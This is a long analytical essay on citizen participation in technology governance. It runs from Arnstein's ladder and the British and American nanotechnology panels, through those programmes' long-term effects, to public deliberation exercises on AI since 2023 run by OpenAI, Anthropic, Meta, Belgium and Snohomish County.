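Sherry Arnstein had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sets out the best-known test of participation, a ladder with eight rungs.

| Rungs | Arnstein's name for the group | What participants can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Sit through attempts to educate or "cure" them |
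| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Hear, speak and sometimes advise, while others keep the right to decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate, hold most of the votes or run the programme |

All the British exercises were tokenism by this standard. Even the healthcare dialogue would reach only consultation, or perhaps placation, because experts and officials still made the decision. The ladder measures who holds power, so it ranks a jury that got no response close to a dialogue that helped direct £15 million.

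Arnstein was thinking of poor neighbourhoods and the programmes meant to help them, where residents had a strong claim to decide. The 88 people advising on a national research budget have a weaker claim. Jones reported the objection that a science minister answers to Parliament and not to a small group of citizens. One participant in the 2006 workshops agreed, saying it "would be a step too far" for the group to take the decision itself. A more reasonable minimum for a national panel is that somebody must consider its advice and answer it before the decision is final, and consultation that doesn't meet this minimum is token.

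Other critics focus more on the sponsor's motives. The British government's ten-year science strategy of 2004 called for early debate so that new technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism". Davies, Kearnes and Macnaghten (2010), in *Nanotechnology and Public Engagement*, argued that British policy treated engagement as a way to restore trust so that nanotechnology could succeed. James Wilsdon, who had helped to popularise upstream engagement, shared this worry, writing in openDemocracy's *Small talk* that some people saw it as "a prophylactic that we swallow early on and then stop worrying about".

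Charles Thorpe and Jane Gregory made an economic version of the charge in *Producing the Post-Fordist Public* (2010). They argued that an economy built on innovation needs a public ready to receive new products, and that engagement exercises help to produce one. In their view, even participants who criticise a product help its promoters, because they show which concerns it has to meet. Singh gave a cruder example, in which a leading British university advertised for a public engagement officer whose duties were to "undertake public relations on behalf of stem-cell researchers".

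Sponsors stated in writing that they hoped engagement would lead to acceptance, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The Halifax jurors said that they grew more excited as they learned, while the American panellists grew more worried. The Nanotechnology Engagement Group found no sign that the British projects had increased public confidence. Still, supporters sometimes promoted engagement as a way to win acceptance. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who studied the NanoJury, took its balanced verdict to mean that scientists and businesses need not fear that engaging the public would bring out only concerns about risk.

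Pierre-Benoît Joly and Alain Kaufmann raised a different concern in *Lost in Translation?* (2008), that engagement exercises could become experiments that mainly served the academics who ran them. The British record gives this concern some support. The projects tested methods and studied how people form opinions, while participants expected officials to use the results. One scientist came to a meeting expecting to talk to the public about science and learned on arrival that the day "was an experiment". The project behind that meeting cost £226,000 and by design made no formal recommendations. Such research is acceptable if the organisers tell people in the invitation that it is research.

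### Whether learning is enough

The Nanotechnology Engagement Group mainly replied that its critics defined success too narrowly. It argued that public engagement rarely leads straight from a recommendation to a new policy, but that it changes the people who take part. Ten of the 11 members of the public it interviewed, and seven of the eight scientists, said taking part was worthwhile. Many participants read advertisements and news about science more critically afterwards.

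Scientists also learned from public deliberation, and this had a concrete effect without any official having to respond. At one meeting, a woman asked whether she should use a sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and none of the scientists could answer. One of them then applied for a grant to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

The defence has limits. People volunteered for the interviews, so those who had enjoyed the projects were probably more willing to talk. Involve, which promotes public participation, also had reason to value it. Small panels are a very expensive way to educate people. The NanoJury's £45,000 works out at about £2,800 for each of 16 jurors, and the group itself accepted that such projects reach too few people to educate the public at large.

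People who practise deliberation and get no response may also reasonably conclude that it is pointless. The American panellists' slight loss of faith in officials is a possible sign of this.

The best case for learning as a benefit of consultation is that institutions can learn from it. EPSRC met members of the public in 2006, heard them ask for more openness, and in 2008 tied a dialogue to a real decision. This doesn't prove that the first exercise caused the second, but it is what we would expect if the group's argument is right. A sponsor can fairly claim this benefit if its next exercise gives the public more influence than the last. If a sponsor cites what everyone learned after each exercise but never changes a decision, the critics are probably right.

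### Signs that an outsider can check

Outsiders can rarely establish a sponsor's motives, and sponsors usually have several. Journalists, campaigners and prospective panellists can more easily check what the sponsor has put on record. Five signs are useful, and anyone can look for the first three before the panel meets.

1. The sponsor has promised in writing to reply, and published the promise. A spoken promise at the launch of the report comes too late to affect how the sponsor runs the exercise.
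2. The promise includes a date. "In the short term" is not a date.
3. A named official is responsible for the reply. An organisation's name is weaker, because each department can assume that another one is dealing with it.
4. The reply takes the recommendations one by one and gives reasons for each rejection. General thanks for a valuable contribution do not count.
5. A budget or rule has changed, and an outsider can compare the version before the panel with the version after it.

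The table scores five exercises by what the published accounts record.

| Exercise | Written promise | Date | Named official | Reasons for rejection | Budget or rule moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK, 2005 | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| People's Inquiry, 2006 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| US forum, 2008 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Healthcare dialogue, 2008 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
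| French debate, 2009–10 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Some of these scores need explaining. Butt made his promise to the NanoJury orally, after the jurors had finished. The Environment Agency had agreed to take the People's Inquiry's findings forward, and it sent a formal reply. EPSRC announced beforehand that the public would have a part in its decision, but seems not to have promised the participants a written answer. A committee advised EPSRC, and Blackwell explained the decision publicly only after a magazine had misreported it. The French debate has partial marks for the ministries' late reply and for a register they had already promised.

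Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the early signs don't guarantee the later ones. The NanoJury had a named official who made a promise in front of an audience, but no reply had come by 2007. The early signs are useful because they give participants grounds for complaint. The jurors knew whom to ask, and Singh could state exactly which promise the government had broken, whereas the American panellists had nobody to hold responsible.

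The fifth sign is the most important and the easiest to misread, because a sponsor can claim credit for a change it had already planned. A refusal with good reasons is better than a token change, so an exercise can treat its participants properly without redirecting any funding. An exercise with none of the first four signs should be presumed token unless the organiser told participants it was only research or education.

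### Getting the same signs from an AI company

Parr doubted that private firms could easily use public input. He asked how even a well-intentioned company could justify to its shareholders stopping work on a product because of vague ethical concerns, and he knew of virtually no good business models for doing so. The Royal Society of Arts had tried to encourage this kind of reflection in companies, but the attempt failed for lack of money.

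One of the British projects did involve a company, the consumer goods firm Unilever. In autumn 2006 Demos worked with Unilever research staff on scenarios about nanotechnology in hair products, oral care products such as toothpaste, and food. Four focus groups in Newcastle and London discussed the scenarios. The organisers reported the findings to Unilever in 2007 but had not published them when *Democratic Technologies* came out, so outsiders could not then check any of the five signs.

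An AI company can make a written promise and name an official as easily as a government can, and perhaps more easily, because a few executives make the main decisions. The official should have authority over the decision, such as the head of the team that approves releases, because a public relations manager can only pass the message on. The company should also name a successor, since staff often change jobs.

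Setting a deadline for the company's reply is harder, because companies keep release plans confidential and change them at short notice. A promise to answer "before the next model" could mean next week or next year. The organiser can ask the company to reply within a fixed number of days of the panel's report, whatever it releases in the meantime, and not to settle the question under discussion until it has replied.

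It is even harder to get companies to explain why they reject recommendations. A company may say that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, help attackers or expose it to lawsuits, and some of these claims will be true. A company can also usually decline to comment, whereas a government official who gives poor reasons can expect questions from legislators and the press. An independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could read the company's full reasons and publish a statement on whether they support the public version.

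It is hardest to prove that a budget or rule changed. Governments publish budgets, and in many countries citizens can request official documents, but a company does not have to disclose how much it spends on testing a model or how many engineers it assigns to a problem. The organiser should therefore choose a question whose answer would appear in a document the company publishes, such as its safety policy or its rules for how a model should behave, and save a copy before the panel meets.

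Even with a saved copy, the company may have already planned the change, which is the problem that made the healthcare dialogue difficult to judge. Before the panel begins, the company could give an independent body a sealed statement of what it would do without consulting the public. The body would open the statement when the company replied to the panel and publish the parts relevant to the panel's question. If the final decision exactly matched the sealed plan, the company would have to explain what the panel had contributed.

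## What the nanotechnology programmes changed in the long run

The organisers of a panel can learn within a year or two whether anyone answered its recommendations, but judging a whole programme takes much longer. The American centres closed in 2016, and most European projects on nanotechnology and the public ended earlier, so enough time has passed to ask what they achieved. This is still uncertain, partly because few people kept the records needed to find out.

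### The backlash that never came

According to Physics Today's *the larger world of nano*, one of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's official reasons for paying social scientists was that they would help "forestall public resistance". By that standard the programmes look successful, since no country saw a consumer revolt on the scale of Europe's rejection of GM food. Organised opposition to nanotechnology, strongest in France, stayed small.

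Engagement may have calmed the public. Nanotechnology may also have spread across ordinary products that gave protesters no target, or people may have stayed quiet because they saw few harms.

Engagement could only have calmed the people it reached, so the 74 panellists of 2008 could not have reassured the rest of the country. Most Americans had barely heard of nanotechnology. In three surveys from 2006 and 2007, cited by Flagg and Knight-Williams (2008) in *Summative Evaluation of NISE Network's Public Forum*, between 19 and 27 percent of people had heard "a lot" or "some" about it. Teaching more people about the science might not have helped either. According to *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a review of the opinion research, knowledge of science rarely predicts attitudes to nanotechnology, while trust, religion and general outlook matter more.

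Europeans did not come to trust nanotechnology over time. *Regulatory assessment of nano-enabled health products in public health interest* summarises a 2020 survey by the European Chemicals Agency, which found that 65 percent of people knew that some products on sale contained nanomaterials, up from 43 percent in 2005. But when people learned that a particular product contained nanomaterials, 62 percent thought it less safe than a product without them, and they tended to avoid it. These people seem to distrust nanomaterials but seldom have occasion to act on their distrust.

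A rough comparison of countries also counts against the idea that engagement prevented a backlash. France held the largest official debate and had the most heated controversy, according to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in the journal NanoEthics. The debate did not start the controversy, because activists had already demonstrated in Grenoble in 2006. According to Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that studies responsible innovation, social scientists had advised Grenoble's officials in 2005 to hold a citizens' conference, but the officials ignored the advice. When the non-profit Vivagora ran public meetings instead, officials did not seriously take part. A supporter of engagement could fairly reply that France never tried it properly.

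That reply does not work for China. The Chinese government spent heavily on nanotechnology and did little public deliberation of this kind, yet no popular movement against nanotechnology followed. Censorship makes Chinese opinion hard to judge, but it did not prevent a bitter public argument about GM food in the same years.

Public calm may have helped engagement rather than resulted from it. In *NISE Net Years 6-10 Evaluation Summary Report*, Bequette, Beyer and colleagues (2017) evaluated the American network of science museums that taught the public about nanotechnology. They thought museums had felt comfortable presenting the subject because the expected backlash had not occurred.

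### Ordinary products and slow harms

In *Settling into the midstream*, the American political scientist Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and predicted that people would soon stop talking about "nano". He reasoned that people care about what a product is for. If a nanomaterial kills germs, American law treats it as a pesticide and it interests the groups that watch pesticides. If it carries medicine to the brain, it is a drug and interests different groups. He therefore expected no campaign group to devote itself to nanotechnology for long.

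Few of the people who argued about titanium dioxide in children's sweets thought of it as a dispute over nanotechnology, although some of the additive's particles are nanoscale. Food manufacturers had used it for decades as a white colouring in sweets and chewing gum. After a French experiment on rats in 2017 raised the possibility of cancer, campaigners pressed for a ban. France stopped its use in food in 2020, and the EU followed in 2022 after its food safety authority said it could not rule out damage to DNA.

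The public also had few disasters to react to. The most alarming report came from China, where researchers linked the deaths of two factory workers and the illness of five others to nanoparticles. They found the same particles in the fluid around the workers' lungs and in the material the workers handled, according to *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement*. But the workshop's ventilation had failed, so other fumes could have been responsible. In 2010 the American site AOL News published a series alleging that nanoparticles could kill and that the government was doing little about it. Bosso found that the series alarmed the technology's promoters but that the public took little notice.

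Harm from a new material can take decades to become apparent, as Bosso pointed out about DDT, whose benefits to farmers were obvious at once. Asbestos is a closer comparison, because the cancers it causes usually develop 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 2008, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. Twenty years without a scandal is therefore encouraging but not conclusive evidence that nanomaterials are safe.

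The people who raised concerns early may have contributed to the lack of visible harm. Annual federal spending on research into nanotechnology's health, safety and environmental risks rose from $34.8 million in fiscal year 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, about 5 percent of the initiative's total. Bosso attributes the creation of two research centres on environmental effects, at Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles, to worries about uncertain risks. If such research kept dangerous materials off the market, early concern helped to prevent a backlash, but nobody has shown that the research had this effect. Citizens' panels supplied little of the pressure for the research.

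Nanotechnology spread into ordinary products without visible harm, which explains the public's calm better than public engagement does. It also explains why countries with very different amounts of engagement had similar outcomes, since the same kinds of products were on sale in all of them.

### Voluntary reporting failed

Regulators first asked companies to report their use of nanomaterials voluntarily. The British environment ministry ran a scheme from September 2006 to September 2008, and the US Environmental Protection Agency opened its own, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, in January 2008. Companies that took part disclosed information and gained little, while their competitors could stay silent.

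| Scheme | Period | Legal duty to report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| British voluntary scheme | 2006–08 | None | About a dozen submissions |
| American stewardship programme | 2008–09 | None | About 30 companies; the agency estimated that around 90 percent of the nanomaterials probably on sale were missing |
| French register | Since 2013 | Yearly, for anyone handling more than 100 grams | More than 600 organisations and about 3,400 declarations in the first year |

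The figures are not strictly comparable, because France also requires distributors to report and one material can appear in several declarations. But the difference is too large for these factors alone to explain.

Bosso blamed path dependence, in which early choices make some later ones very hard, for the American agency not ordering companies to report. To get the main chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, legislators let about 62,000 existing chemicals, including silica, stay on the market without systematic testing. Companies could also keep data from the public by labelling it confidential business information. After a federal court narrowed the agency's power to restrict asbestos in 1991, the agency did not try to take any other substance off the market. In December 2011, its inspector general reported that the agency lacked the information and procedures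 to manage the risks of nanomaterials.

Bosso thought that fundamental reform usually needs a crisis of public confidence. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* changed American pesticide policy, the Three Mile Island accident changed attitudes to nuclear power, and mad cow disease changed European food safety. Nanotechnology had no such crisis. Democrats in Congress tried to update the chemicals law in 2009 and 2010 but failed, even though they had support from some global chemical companies that already had to meet stricter European rules.

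Congress passed a new chemicals law in 2016, as Bosso's paper was going to press. He wrote that chemical companies and their critics had both come to see reform as essential, partly because new nanomaterials were already arriving. The law gave regulators more power to review chemicals already on sale, though critics thought the improvement modest. In January 2017 the agency required makers of nanoscale materials to file a one-time report, nine years after it first asked companies to report voluntarily.

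### Who drove the European rules

The EU moved earlier and further. Since July 2013, cosmetics companies have had to print the word "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial in a list of ingredients, and food companies have had to do the same since December 2014. Manufacturers must also notify the European Commission before they sell most cosmetics containing nanomaterials. In 2020 the EU added requirements for nanomaterials to REACH, its main chemicals regulation. It decided against an EU-wide register, but Denmark and Belgium followed France in creating national ones.

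The EU adopted part of what NanoJury UK had asked for in 2005, but this is weak evidence that public deliberation influenced the rules. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended both labels and safety tests in 2004, and the jurors had no direct way to influence European law.

Toxicologists and campaigners have a better claim than the deliberation programmes to credit for the EU's rule on labelling nanomaterials in cosmetics. Toxicologists showed that a particle's size and shape could change its effects, which gave legislators a reason to treat nanomaterials separately. Friends of the Earth and consumer organisations campaigned about their use in sunscreens and cosmetics. In April 2009 the European Parliament rejected the Commission's view that existing law was adequate and demanded that nanomaterials be labelled. The EU was already rewriting its cosmetics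 law, so members of the Parliament could add the labelling rule to a bill that was going to pass anyway.

The French register came out of national talks on environmental policy that included unions, employers and environmental groups and took place before the public debate.

Smallman (2017) argued that public dialogues had limited effect on policy partly because the public and policymakers saw the problems of new technologies differently. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress* compared ten years of British public dialogues on new technologies with reports by experts and policymakers. The public generally supported new science but saw its risks and ethical problems as unpredictable and built into it. Experts and policymakers thought more research would make the same problems manageable. An official who holds the experts' view can answer a request for toxicity tests far more easily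 than a worry that nobody will be in control.

### Scholars and their networks

The clearest long-term results are people and organisations. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, tested whether the Arizona State centre had created a research community. They traced co-authorship across 1,760 academic papers on social aspects of nanotechnology, published between 1990 and March 2013. Among 467 authors with at least two papers each, the centre's senior researchers averaged about seven links to co-authors, against two for people outside the centre. The senior researchers also wrote with colleagues in 22 countries.

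The network was loose, and only 40 percent of its authors belonged to a connected group. Youtie and colleagues said they could not establish that the centre had caused the network to form, since any large, well-funded centre would attract co-authors. The centre's grant paid for the study, and two of the study's four authors, Michael Reinsborough and Erik Fisher, listed Arizona State among their affiliations.

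The centre's citation figures are also less impressive than they first appear. Youtie and colleagues reported that it produced more than 10 percent of the papers and received 14 percent of the citations, almost a third more than its share of papers would predict. But they also associated 292 of the 1,760 papers, about 17 percent, with the centre. On that count, its papers received slightly fewer citations than average.

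The best finding is that about 35 percent of the citations to the centre's papers came from articles in the physical and biological sciences, although natural scientists seldom cite social research. Interviews also revealed influence that citation counts miss. When some environmental scientists who had worked with the centre wrote up a study of nanoparticles, they named foods that children were likely to eat, but did not cite the centre.

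Scholars kept their organisations going by dropping the word "nano". The Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies, which American and foreign researchers had founded together, became the Society for the Studies of New and Emerging Technologies. In *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference*, Bensaude-Vincent (2021) argued that France's NanoRESP forum, which opened in 2013, had more modest aims than the earlier public dialogues. Supporters had hoped that citizens and scientists would shape research together, but by the 2010s the two groups were mostly learning from one another.

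Bosso thought the American funding had produced a valuable group of experts, independent of industry and government, who now teach in universities. He conceded that they were no substitute for a permanent institution with a mandate and a budget. After 2016 the United States had no such institution for nanotechnology, because federal funding for social research on it had largely ended.

### The museum network

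The National Science Foundation spent more on science museums than on the two university centres. The Nanoscale Informal Science Education Network (NISE Net) received $41.7 million over eleven and a half years, compared with $23.8 million for the centres. It grew to 598 partner organisations, and Bequette and colleagues reported that about 2,700 educators and scientists took part.

The grant made the difference here. *Engaging Public Audiences in Nanoscale Science and Engineering Nationwide*, a talk on the network's origins, described earlier research in which neither museums nor research centres had shown much interest in presenting nanotechnology because they assumed their visitors would not care.

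NISE Net's evaluators estimated that it reached 30.4 million people between 2008 and 2015, more than 23 million of them through one 400-square-foot hands-on exhibition that went to 149 sites. The number of different people is probably lower. For the network's 2014 NanoDays festival, NISE Network (2015) estimated 458,000 "encounters", so someone who came on two days could be counted twice.

Deliberation was a very small part of this work. Museums held evening forums where people heard two speakers and then discussed questions such as when companies should be allowed to sell medical and cosmetic products that use nanotechnology. Flagg and Knight-Williams evaluated three of these forums in 2008. In total, 78 people registered for them and 45 came. Of the 32 who completed both questionnaires, half worked in science or medicine.

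The forums did affect this small group. Beforehand, about a tenth thought it important to tell friends and family about the technology's risks. Afterwards about two-thirds did, and the same share thought it important to tell them about its benefits. There was no comparison group, and only 17 people answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

NISE Net's lasting achievement was to teach museums how to work together. Its long-term goal was to raise the whole country's awareness of nanotechnology, but its leaders did not expect to reach that goal before its funding ended, and the network never found out whether it had. In 2016 it became the National Informal STEM Education Network, keeping its initials. Later projects covered chemistry, space and synthetic biology, the last through conversations between scientists and the public. In NISE Network's *Report to Partners* (2017), 91 percent of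 the professionals involved said the network's methods helped them explain other scientific subjects.

### Responsible innovation

Research funders in Britain and the EU took up some of the ideas behind anticipatory governance under the name of responsible innovation. In 2013 EPSRC, the council that had run the nanomedicine dialogue, adopted a framework under which it asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Jack Stilgoe and Phil Macnaghten, who had both worked on nanotechnology and the public, helped develop it.

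An early version affected a decision about a British experiment in 2011. Researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high, to test equipment for cooling the climate. An outside panel wanted them to do more to consult the public first, and the council postponed the test. The researchers cancelled it in 2012, citing a patent dispute and the lack of rules for such experiments.

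The European Commission published a code of conduct for responsible nanotechnology research in 2008 and later extended the idea to all the research it funded. Its main programme on science and society had a budget of €462 million between 2014 and 2020, about 0.6 percent of the budget for the EU's research programme. The EU did not continue science and society as a separate programme after 2020.

Responsible innovation has lasted longest where a funder built it into the way it awards grants. Elsewhere it has sometimes been little more than a phrase for applicants to include. Nerlich complained on the Making Science Public blog in 2018 that responsible innovation and anticipatory governance were "extremely fuzzy", and that science communicators had acquired heavy responsibilities without being told how to meet them. Nanotechnology was only one source of the idea. European scholars had practised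 similar forms of technology assessment since the 1980s, and those Youtie and colleagues interviewed saw the Arizona centre as proof that familiar ideas could work on a large scale.

### The Initiative's own view of the legacy

At its workshop in July 2024, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office credited the two centres with new methods for science communication, foresight, governance and training. It added that scholars had since applied these lessons to biotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. It did not name a nanotechnology product, rule or research priority that had changed as a result.

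The office's aims had changed since the early 2000s. In its report on the workshop, it advised agencies to move beyond seeking public acceptance, which it now called a minimal goal, and to include people who were sceptical of a technology. One of the workshop's organisers, Jason Delborne, had co-written the critical study of the Madison panel in the 2008 forum. His involvement is a small sign that individuals carried the lessons forward, even though the government had let its links with social scientists weaken.

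The participants also wanted new measures of success. Research agencies usually count patents and publications or track sales. The report suggested measuring how well research responds to communities' needs and how fairly its risks and benefits are distributed. More than two decades after the initiative began, its officials were still discussing how to measure responsible development.

### Records an AI programme should keep

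The table sets out how much credit the nanotechnology programmes deserve for each possible result, and what record would have made the judgement firmer.

| Possible result | Credit due to the programmes | Missing record |
|---|---|---|
| No public backlash | Little | The same survey questions, repeated in countries with and without engagement |
| Labels and registers | Little; more to toxicologists and campaigners | A dated account of who proposed each rule and what officials had already drafted |
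| Trained people and lasting networks | Most of it | The later careers of staff, students and panellists |
| Responsible innovation | Some, especially in Britain | Funding decisions from before and after its adoption |
| Different research or products | Unclear outside a few laboratories | Decisions in similar laboratories that had no visitor |

An AI programme should start with the surveys, because nobody can go back and measure earlier opinion. The EU funded NANOPINION to monitor public opinion on nanotechnology, but the project ran only from May 2012 to October 2014, according to its *Project Final Report*. A short set of questions about AI, asked every year in the same words for at least ten years, would be more useful than a larger study that ends after two years. The programme should include at least one country that does little public deliberation.

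Companies need to be legally required to report harm. Few volunteered information about nanomaterials, and AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. A compulsory register of serious incidents would also help to show whether the public is calm because the technology is safe or because people do not know about any harm.

The programme should archive promises as well as results. Historians at the Santa Barbara centre reported that nanotechnology had far fewer technician jobs than its promoters had projected (McCray, Mody and colleagues, 2016, in *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities*). They could make this comparison because someone had kept the projections. Nanotechnology had no formal archives, however, so they had to share documents they had each tracked down. AI companies publish their forecasts and safety policies mostly on web pages that they can change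 at any time, so an archivist should copy these pages from the programme's first day.

Long-term follow-up costs money after the main programme has finished, when sponsors have usually moved on. Setting aside 3 percent of the two university centres' budget would have provided about $700,000, enough for an independent team to trace the participants and repeat a survey five and ten years later. A sponsor should place that money with an outside body at the start, so that the programme cannot spend it on more workshops.

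## How public deliberation on AI has been done since 2023

AI companies began asking the public for advice in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made their products famous. A national government, a county council and an international coalition of campaigners have since organised or proposed exercises of their own. Most participants discussed how a chatbot should behave or how public bodies should use AI, but in September 2026 two scholars proposed a world citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop frontier AI.

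### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams with ideas for letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore (2026), a Yale University political theorist who had advised the programme.

The teams in OpenAI's programme tested methods with participants they recruited themselves. One team asked about 100 Americans how far a chatbot should adapt to its user, then used a language model to condense their answers into five statements that together represented the group. OpenAI told applicants from the start that the results would not bind it. It also limited the subject to how AI systems should behave within the law, which excluded the question of whether OpenAI should train its next model.

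In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team, Collective Alignment, to collect public input and build it into its models. Landemore wrote that the programme "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

The new team published its main exercise in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers from AI models, and compared their judgements with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. The judgements mostly matched the rules. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules, declined to change others, and published lists of both. That is a better reply than most of the nanotechnology panels received. But the exercise was a survey, in which people answered alone, heard no witnesses and reacted to a document OpenAI had already written.

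OpenAI has since made broader commitments. Its June 2026 policy agenda put "democratization" first among its five principles (OpenAI, 2026). In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The Model Spec is a good subject for a panel because OpenAI publishes each version with its date.

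In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) doubted that such commitments meant much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Austin replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

### Anthropic's constitution with public input

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, the model evaluates its draft answers against the principles and learns to produce answers that fit them better. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what the principles should be.

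The participants used Polis, an online tool. Each person read short statements, voted to agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements for others to vote on. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept the statements that every group supported. They then merged duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as instructions to a model.

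Only about half of the public's principles matched those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each set of principles. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in some areas.

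Landemore treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. But it is a single experiment, and a bias test covers only a small part of how a chatbot behaves. The exercise also lacked the argument and questioning that make a panel deliberative, because participants could vote on statements but never spoke to one another.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution based on the experiment. Outsiders could check this against the earlier constitution, but one principle is a small change for an exercise that collected 38,000 votes.

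In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took a week and reached 81 times as many people as the Polis exercise, but they included only people who already used Claude, and Anthropic did not ask them to decide anything. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with advice from outside experts and Claude. Landemore asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to open the next revision to the public.

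### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran the exercises whose formats were closest to those used for nanotechnology. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls. Their first forum, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality and involved nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, with more than 1,000 participants each.

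Participants met online in small groups, and software managed the queue of speakers. They read balanced briefings and asked experts questions. Stanford also surveyed a control group, which the 2008 American nanotechnology forum did not have.

The 2023 forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human, and chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, as long as the company tells users. Companies can easily meet that condition. Meta chose the subject, and the questions, such as how long to keep data and how to handle cultural differences, were ones a product team would want answered anyway. Meta was also free to decide what to do with the answers.

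Landemore called the forums "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and asked Meta to turn them into a standing institution. Meta then joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and other companies in a 2025 Stanford forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. A shared forum makes it harder for any one company to shape the question, but each company can also leave it to the others to respond.

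### Belgium's citizens' panel

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April, discussed what part AI should play in the EU, and wrote nine key messages.

The EU had already made its biggest decision on AI. Negotiators agreed the text of the AI Act, its main AI law, in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 while the panel was still meeting. The panel could advise on the EU's longer-term strategy, but the French debate of 2009 had shown that people react badly when the main choice has been made before they are consulted.

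The Belgian government could pass the messages on to other EU governments but couldn't commit them to replying, and its presidency ended in June. NanoJury UK had a similar problem. A panel that discussed a draft law and reported to the committee amending it would have had someone to respond to its messages.

### The assembly in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly, in spring 2026. It began with reporting by the radio station KNKX and Cascade PBS, which used public records to show that officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026). Two county council members, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly, which the non-profit Civic Genius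 ran.

Thousands of residents received letters, and the organisers chose a representative group from those who replied. Accounts differ on its size. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40 residents at the first weekend in May. KNKX and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* give 29, and Mehr Demokratie puts the work at around 40 hours each. New America's total of more than 1,000 hours fits 29 people (1,160 hours) better than 40 (1,600 hours). If 40 people started and 29 finished, more than a quarter dropped out, compared with about one in seven at the 2008 forum.

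Participants received $500 and childcare. The $500 works out to $12.50 an hour over 40 hours, well below Washington State's minimum wage of about $17. The 2008 forum also paid $500, and American prices have risen by about half since then.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* describes the assembly's question as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". That wording assumes the county should use AI. On the first weekend, members saw a list of the AI tools the county already had, including licence plate cameras and a system that prompts emergency call handlers with questions. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

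The assembly heard from law and technology professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employees. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several participants and Nehring disliked this because the assembly was writing rules for people it never met. In the British nanotechnology dialogues, having officials attend and listen had proved more useful.

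Some participants in Snohomish wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators steered them back to the county's own use of AI. Moderators at the 2008 forum had treated questions about pollution in the same way. A few Snohomish participants wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix. This was a reasonable compromise, and Civic Genius could have offered it at the start. It kept the main report within the council's powers without hiding what people wanted to say.

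On the last day, participants voted anonymously by phone and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, each of which needed 80 percent support to pass. They wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff, which would classify each system by risk and arrange audits.

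One recommendation, that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79 percent support. If all 29 people voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have carried it. The report still listed it as having "broad support". A high threshold protects a panel from the charge that a bare majority pushed something through, but it can remove the recommendation that a council would find hardest to accept. Publishing the votes for every proposal, as the assembly did for those with majority support, solves most of that problem.

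The participants presented their report on 8 July to the council, which recognised their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Council members told KNKX that they would take the recommendations seriously and consider adopting them into law. This public promise from named officials is more than the American panellists had in 2008, but it is weak because it commits the members only to considering the recommendations and sets no date. The council could adopt the rule on emails within weeks.

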